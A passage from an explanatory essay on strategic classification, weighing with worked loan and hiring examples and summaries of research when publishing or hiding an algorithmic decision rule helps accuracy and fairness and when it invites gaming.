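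A cruder method, leaving out the habits that are easiest to change, may sometimes be enough. In another simulation for income, the researchers excluded the most easily changed half of the habits and fitted an ordinary rule to the rest. Its error after disclosure was $3.60, compared with $3.59 for the robust rule and $3.88 for an ordinary rule that could use every habit. SCHUFA's published score has some of the same protection, because people can gain many of its points only over time.

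Both methods can also take away people's ability to improve their results. *C* measures how hard a habit is to change, but not whether changing it does any good. A lender that used *C* without considering cause and effect could reduce the reward for paying down a card just because many people find it easy, even if doing so made them safer borrowers. Carla could then read the whole rule and find that the $600 no longer got her the loan.

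## When secrecy protects a decision rule and when it backfires

The Kenyan experiment measured how much accuracy a scoring rule loses when it is published. Strategic classification, the theory of how people change their behaviour in response to decision rules, helps explain when publication does damage and who bears the burden of preventing it. The standard model comes from a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) restates this model but drops one of its main assumptions, that everyone knows the exact rule.

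### Raising the pass mark

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, ten at every whole-number score from 0 to 99. The 400 applicants with at least 60 points would repay a loan and the others would not. A loan is worth $100 to each applicant. Brokers sell extra points for $10 each, for instance by renting out authorized-user spots on strangers' credit cards, but buying points doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

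The bank moves first and publishes a pass mark. Each applicant then weighs the value of the loan against the price of the missing points. Someone with a natural score of *x* chooses the final score *x\** that maximises

$$100\,h(x^*)-10\,(x^*-x)$$

where *h* is 1 if the bank accepts that score and 0 if it doesn't. Applicants who already pass buy nothing. The others buy just enough points to pass if they need ten or fewer, and otherwise give up. (Assume that people who would only break even still buy.)

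With a mark of 60, everyone from 50 to 59 buys enough points to pass, and the bank lends to 100 people who won't repay. The bank can foresee this and raise the mark to 70. Someone with 59 points would then need 11 more, which cost more than the loan is worth. Lena, a reliable borrower with 62 points, can still pass by paying $80 for eight more.

| Published pass mark | Unreliable applicants accepted | Reliable applicants refused | What reliable applicants pay for points |
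|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0 | $0 |
| 65 | 50 | 0 | $1,500 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | $5,500 |

At 70 the bank makes no mistakes, but Lena, who was already reliable, has paid $80 to prove it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli et al., 2019) calls the average cost to qualified people the social burden, and shows that it grows as a decision-maker guards against gaming. Here it is $13.75 per reliable applicant, which goes to the brokers.

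These results assume that everyone knows the mark and responds sensibly, that the bank knows what a point costs, and that a point costs everyone the same. Suppose half the applicants at each score have relatives who will add them to old credit cards, so that a point costs them only $5. They can afford 20 points, while the others can afford 10. No single mark works for both groups. At 70, the bank accepts 50 unreliable people with helpful relatives. At 80, it refuses 50 reliable people without them. At 75, it makes 25 mistakes of each kind.

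Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019) found the same pattern in a more general model, in which the decision-maker wrongly accepts some members of the group with lower costs and wrongly refuses some members of the other. They also found that subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. If the bank paid half the price of points for people without helpful relatives, it could raise the pass mark to 80 and make no mistakes. But reliable applicants with 75 points in either group, who used to pass without paying, would then have to pay $25.

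### Hiding the mark

At best, if the bank hid a mark of 60, every decision would be right and nobody would pay a broker. This depends on applicants not trying to guess the mark.

Suppose a rumour spreads that the mark is 60. If the rumour is true, the bank lends to the same 100 unreliable people as it would have if it had published the mark. But suppose the bank has secretly raised the mark to 70 to be safe. The 100 people who score from 50 to 59 waste their money and fail. The 100 reliable people who score from 60 to 69 believe they already pass, so they buy nothing and fail too. If the bank had published the mark of 70, it would have made no mistakes.

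Ghalme and colleagues (2021) define the price of opacity as the error rate when a decision-maker hides a rule minus the error rate when it publishes the same rule. Hiding the mark of 70 makes the bank wrongly refuse 100 of its 1,000 applicants, so the price of opacity is ten percentage points. The price of opacity can also be negative. For example, hiding a mark of 60 saves the bank 100 bad loans if nobody guesses it.

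Which of these happens depends on how people guess. Hikri and Rosenfeld point out that when users are uncertain about a rule, the decision-maker can become uncertain about how they will respond. A bank that had heard the rumour could set the mark at 61, which would refuse everyone who had bought points and wrongly refuse only the ten people with a natural score of 60. A bank that hadn't heard it would have to guess where applicants think the mark is.

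Applicants often have better information than rumour because they know how the decision-maker behaved in the past. For example, universities publish cutoff scores from previous years. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who keeps adjusting its rule while applicants respond to a weighted average of the earlier versions.

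Suppose the bank lets each applicant submit one document as proof of income, and has accepted payslips for years. It discovers a wave of forged payslips and secretly switches to tax returns. Honest applicants have both documents and bring whichever has worked better in the past, giving each decision 90% of the weight of the next one. The new practice outweighs the old only after seven decisions, so the bank refuses seven honest people who brought a payslip. It would have refused none of them if it had announced the switch.

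With this rate of forgetting, Shao and colleagues show that hiding the current rule can multiply a decision-maker's mistakes by about ten, or by more if people forget more slowly. Hiding the rule can also make it harder for the decision-maker to learn. An applicant who has to guess the rule may change her file in ways that don't help her, and the bank can no longer tell what it originally looked like. If she knew she couldn't pass, she would leave her file alone and the bank could study it. If 20 different files can end up looking the same, the bank may make about 20 times as many mistakes.

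These are worst cases, in which applicants arrive in the most harmful order. The model also assumes that some rule would judge everyone correctly if people knew it, and that the decision-maker eventually learns the truth about each person. The second assumption fails for a bank, which never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. The result is most relevant to decision-makers who often retrain their models, because they have the most to gain from announcing changes. If a bank instead settles on a good rule and keeps it, applicants' guesses will catch up.

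### An employer that gains at its applicants' expense

Hiding a rule also gives applicants who can get by on a hidden factor less reason to improve, and a decision-maker might never notice this in its error rate. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) modelled an employer that looks at two facts about each applicant. One is education, which makes people more productive and which everyone knows the employer considers. The other, such as whether an applicant wears glasses, only correlates with talent, and applicants can't guess what it is.

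Suppose 100 people apply for jobs that pay $100,000, and half of them are talented. Without a degree, a talented worker produces $160,000 of work and an untalented worker produces nothing. A degree adds $40,000 to anyone's output. It costs talented applicants $60,000 in fees and effort, and untalented applicants $120,000. Of the talented applicants, 80% wear glasses, compared with 20% of the untalented ones.

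While the rule is secret, one stable outcome is that nobody gets a degree and the employer hires the 50 people with glasses. A talented applicant already has an 80% chance of a job, so she won't pay $60,000 for a degree to make it certain. Once the employer publishes the rule, everyone buys glasses, so glasses no longer indicate talent. The employer then hires only people with degrees, which only talented applicants find worth the cost.

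| | Secret rule | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Talented people hired | 40 | 50 |
| Others hired | 10 | 0 |
| Employer's profit | $1.4 million | $5 million |
| Applicants' total gain after paying for degrees | $5 million | $2 million |

The employer gains from publishing its rule even though gaming has made one of the rule's two factors worthless. Wang and colleagues find that this can happen even when the hidden factor is a good guide to talent, because talented people can then rely on that factor and have little reason to study while the rule is secret. In most cases where the employer prefers openness, the applicants prefer secrecy, and vice versa.

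Sometimes both sides gain. If a degree cost each applicant about $40,000, all 100 would get one and the employer would hire them all. The employer would make $2 million in profit, and the applicants would gain $6 million in total.

The model requires a public factor that improves people's work and that talented people can acquire more cheaply, and a hidden factor that costs almost nothing to fake. It also measures only money. Under the secret rule, the ten talented applicants without glasses would have been rejected without knowing why, and publishing the rule gives them a way to get hired. But the model is a useful warning that people can understand a rule better and still be worse off, because they now have to compete on something expensive.

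### Announcing several possible rules

A decision-maker can also publish partial information about its rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld model a decision-maker that announces a set of possible rules and privately chooses which one to use, while a regulator limits how vague the announcement can be. They assume that people are cautious and change their behaviour only if doing so guarantees success under every rule in the set.

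They give the example of a coding interview that will cover either problem-solving or algorithms. Suppose the job is worth $100 to a candidate and cramming for one topic costs $60. If the company names the topic, a weak candidate crams and gets in. If it says only that it will pick one of the two, he would have to spend $120 to prepare for both, so he gives up. Strong candidates already know both topics. The company therefore screens out crammers as well as if it tested both topics, while testing only one.

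On artificial data designed to show the effect, a rule trained without accounting for gaming got 62.9% of decisions right once simulated users had responded to it. A fully published rule that accounted for gaming got 88.4% right. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. In tests on US employment data, again with simulated behaviour, accuracy rose as the regulator permitted more vagueness and then levelled off. The best amount of vagueness lay between full openness and full secrecy.

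However, the training program had to choose the rule and the vagueness together. When the researchers instead made a finished rule vague, accuracy soon fell to 50%, the same as a coin toss. A company therefore can't expect this benefit just from leaving the numbers out of its public explanation.

Being vague only about the pass mark achieves less. Suppose the mark is 60, but the bank says only that it is between 60 and 70. To be safe, Lena pays $80 to reach 70, although her 62 points were enough. Unreliable applicants below 60 can't afford to reach 70, so they give up. The bank makes the same decisions, and Lena pays the same amount, as if the bank had published a mark of 70.

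With the announced range, Lena knows that 70 points will be enough, whatever mark the bank chooses, and she can plan for that even if it turns out to be more than she needed. A list of factors gives her no such guarantee. But the range deters only people who won't take a chance. A fraudster applying under many names can risk some rejections, and one who learns the true mark from an employee needs only enough points to reach it.

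### The conditions for harmful gaming

These models assume that people can game the rule. In 2019, two law professors, Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argued that this is true less often than decision-makers claim. On their account, disclosing a piece of information leads to harmful gaming only if all of the following hold:

- the proxy is only loosely tied to the quality the decision-maker cares about;
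- people can change it;
- the change is worth what it costs them, including when they have to change several things together;
- the change doesn't make them more deserving of a good decision.

A rented credit-card account meets all four conditions. SCHUFA's reward for living at one address for twenty years does not, because nobody can arrange that in time for a loan. Paying down a card balance doesn't either, at least if borrowers with less debt are safer. A lender can apply the conditions to one factor at a time, so having one factor that is easy to fake doesn't justify hiding the rest.

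Cofone and Strandburg don't regard all deception as harmful gaming. If hiring software has learned racial bias, an applicant who changes her name on her resume corrects its error. They say the same of a prisoner who hides a drug addiction from parole software, if the software predicts any re-arrest but the parole board cares only about violence. That example is harder to accept, because the lie improves the decision only if the prisoner is peaceful, and a violent prisoner has the same reason to lie.

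They also argue that complex models are hard to game because people can't tell which combination of changes would help. This is true of most individuals, but complexity protects less against someone with a program that can try thousands of combinations.

Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky take the danger more seriously in *The Algorithm Game* (2018). According to Cofone and Strandburg, Bambauer and Zarsky distinguish four gaming strategies. Suppose airport software flags passengers who pay cash for last-minute tickets, and a drug ring finds out. Its couriers can fly from an airport that doesn't use the software (avoidance), book two weeks ahead by credit card (altered conduct), or hack the airline's records to make it look as if they did (altered input). The ring can also send crowds of innocent passengers with last-minute cash tickets to overwhelm the officers (obfuscation).

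Cofone and Strandburg reply that in most settings the only realistic threat is that people will change their conduct. People who want a loan or a job rarely gain from avoiding the decision or swamping the system, and decision-makers can get records from third parties. Changing conduct also has drawbacks. Smugglers, for example, presumably pay cash for a reason, such as leaving fewer traces, and would lose that benefit if they stopped.

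This reply works well for ordinary applicants but is weaker for organised groups, which have the resources to use all four strategies. Cofone and Strandburg themselves mention two reasons why gaming a program may do more harm than gaming a person. One program can replace thousands of officials, so a trick that works on it will work everywhere it is used. And an interviewer may notice that every candidate now wears a suit and stop giving credit for it, whereas a program will keep giving credit until someone updates it.

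Tax audits expose a gap in the four conditions. Bernard Harcourt argued that if the US tax authority published which groups it audits, people outside those groups would cheat more. A bookshop owner who learns that the authority audits only restaurants can hide more of her income without changing any of her features. Revealing a factor that people can't change may therefore do harm when the rule decides whom to investigate. This argument supports secrecy much more for detection rules, such as the indicators in SyRI, than for rules about who qualifies for a loan.

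### Errors as grounds for demanding disclosure

Decision-makers may also want secrecy for their own reasons. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that those who make important decisions act partly on the public's behalf, and that warnings about gaming can help them hide careless or biased design. New York City officials, for instance, defended the secrecy of the school admissions lottery partly by saying that parents would game it. Much of the result depends on a random number assigned to each child, which parents can't change. Knowing the number would mainly help a family judge which schools their child was likely to get into.

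Their remedy would first require decision-makers to publish how often they wrongly approve or refuse people, with separate figures for each type of error, both overall and for different social groups. Nobody can use this information to game a rule. The breakdown by group matters because an overall error rate of 10% can hide rates of 3% in one group and 35% in another.

If a rule makes few errors of either kind, Cofone and Strandburg expect it to be hard to game, because whatever makes it accurate is usually hard to fake. They imagine a charity that hires people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years. Hardly anyone would do that just to get the job. If the charity asked for only ten hours in total, many people could fake their commitment, but ten hours would be a poor measure of commitment even if nobody tried to game the rule.

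If a rule produces many false positives and many false negatives, secrecy has little accuracy to protect, so broad disclosure would usually be required. Rotterdam's welfare model would be a candidate for such disclosure.

For rules in between, the pattern of errors matters. A lender that refuses many reliable borrowers but makes few bad loans may sincerely fear gaming, since it clearly tries to avoid undeserved approvals. If a lender already tolerates many bad loans, its sudden concern about gaming is suspicious. Marked differences between groups, or an imbalance between wrongful refusals and undeserved approvals that the decision-maker can't justify, would create a presumption in favour of disclosure. The decision-maker could rebut that presumption, and disclosure could happen in stages, with an auditor or a court seeing the details before the public.

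This test is weak because it measures a rule's errors while the rule is still secret. The bank with the hidden mark of 60 made no errors until it published the mark, and then it made 100. Cofone and Strandburg allow an exception for accurate rules that depend on a fragile connection. For example, police may identify gang members by watching who enters the gang's hideout, but only until the gang finds out and moves. Since machine learning uses whatever correlates with the outcome, such connections may be more common than Cofone and Strandburg suppose. Inaccurate rules can also get worse when published, as the inaccurate Kenyan rules did on average.

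Lenders would also struggle to count wrongful refusals, because people who don't get a loan can't show that they would have repaid it. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more closely and, where no error rates exist, comparing outcomes across groups. They add that a decision-maker who can't estimate an important system's errors fails a minimum standard.

### What each form of disclosure gives away

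They argue in both articles that disclosure can be partial. For a rule such as a loan score, the options compare roughly as follows.

| What the decision-maker discloses | What an affected person gains | What an adversary gains |
|---|---|---|
| The factors | She can check those records for errors and stop worrying about the rest | A list of things to fake, but no idea which are worth faking |
| Their directions | She can avoid harming herself by accident | The right way to push each factor |
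| Their weights | She can put her effort where it counts most | The cheapest trick |
| The threshold | She knows whether she qualifies and when she has done enough | The smallest amount of faking that will work |
| A simulator | She can try out a plan without understanding the model | A place to test false profiles until one passes |
| Personal warnings | She learns of a danger in time to avoid it | A signal to change tactics or abandon an account |
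| Full detail, to auditors only | An expert can find faults that harm her, but she learns nothing she can plan with | Nothing, unless an auditor leaks it |

Cofone and Strandburg favour disclosing factors without weights in many cases, and say that banks and credit bureaus already do this. This is an easy improvement on disclosing nothing, but it wouldn't have told Carla how much debt to pay off. It is also unclear how much protection withholding the weights provides. The Kenyan experiment compared showing people the whole formula with showing them none of it, so we can't tell from it which intermediate level of disclosure causes the damage.

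A lender can publish some of its scoring weights and keep others secret. For example, it could publish how many points people lose for late payments but withhold the exact value of being an authorised user on someone else's card. Applicants could then predict most of their score, including the parts they can honestly improve.

Simulators and warnings are easier to control than published documents, because the decision-maker knows who receives them. A bank could let each verified person run a few tests a month. A ride-hailing company could warn Hanna that her rating is close to the limit without revealing any fraud indicator. Telling her that it suspects her of inventing trips is riskier, because a guilty driver could then destroy the evidence. If the company does suspect her, she needs a chance to respond before it closes her account, but not necessarily before it starts investigating.

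Auditors can also protect people by discovering that a factor is useless or discriminatory, which Hanna couldn't do even with a simulator. Cofone and Strandburg warn that intermediaries have their own interests, so it matters who pays them. An audit can't replace advance notice, because people can't learn from an auditor's report how to behave.

How much an adversary gains from learning a secret rule depends on how many applications he makes. Suppose it costs $10,000 to work out the rule by trial and error, and a successful application is worth $100. No individual would pay that. A gang with 1,000 false identities would, because it could make $100,000, and publishing the rule would save it only a tenth of that. A gang with 50 identities could make only $5,000, so secrecy keeps it out, but it also leaves Lena guessing at the rule. If the bank changes the rule every month, the large gang has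 to spend another $10,000 each time, and Lena has to start guessing again.

To guard against large gangs, the bank needs to check that applicants exist and that their documents are real. It can keep the details of those checks secret with little harm to honest people, since Lena can submit a real payslip without knowing how the bank spots forged ones. But she needs someone to hear her case if the check flags her by mistake. Auditors also need to see what the check looks for. Otherwise the bank could move an unpopular factor, such as a recent change of address, from its published score to its secret fraud check and keep excluding the same people.
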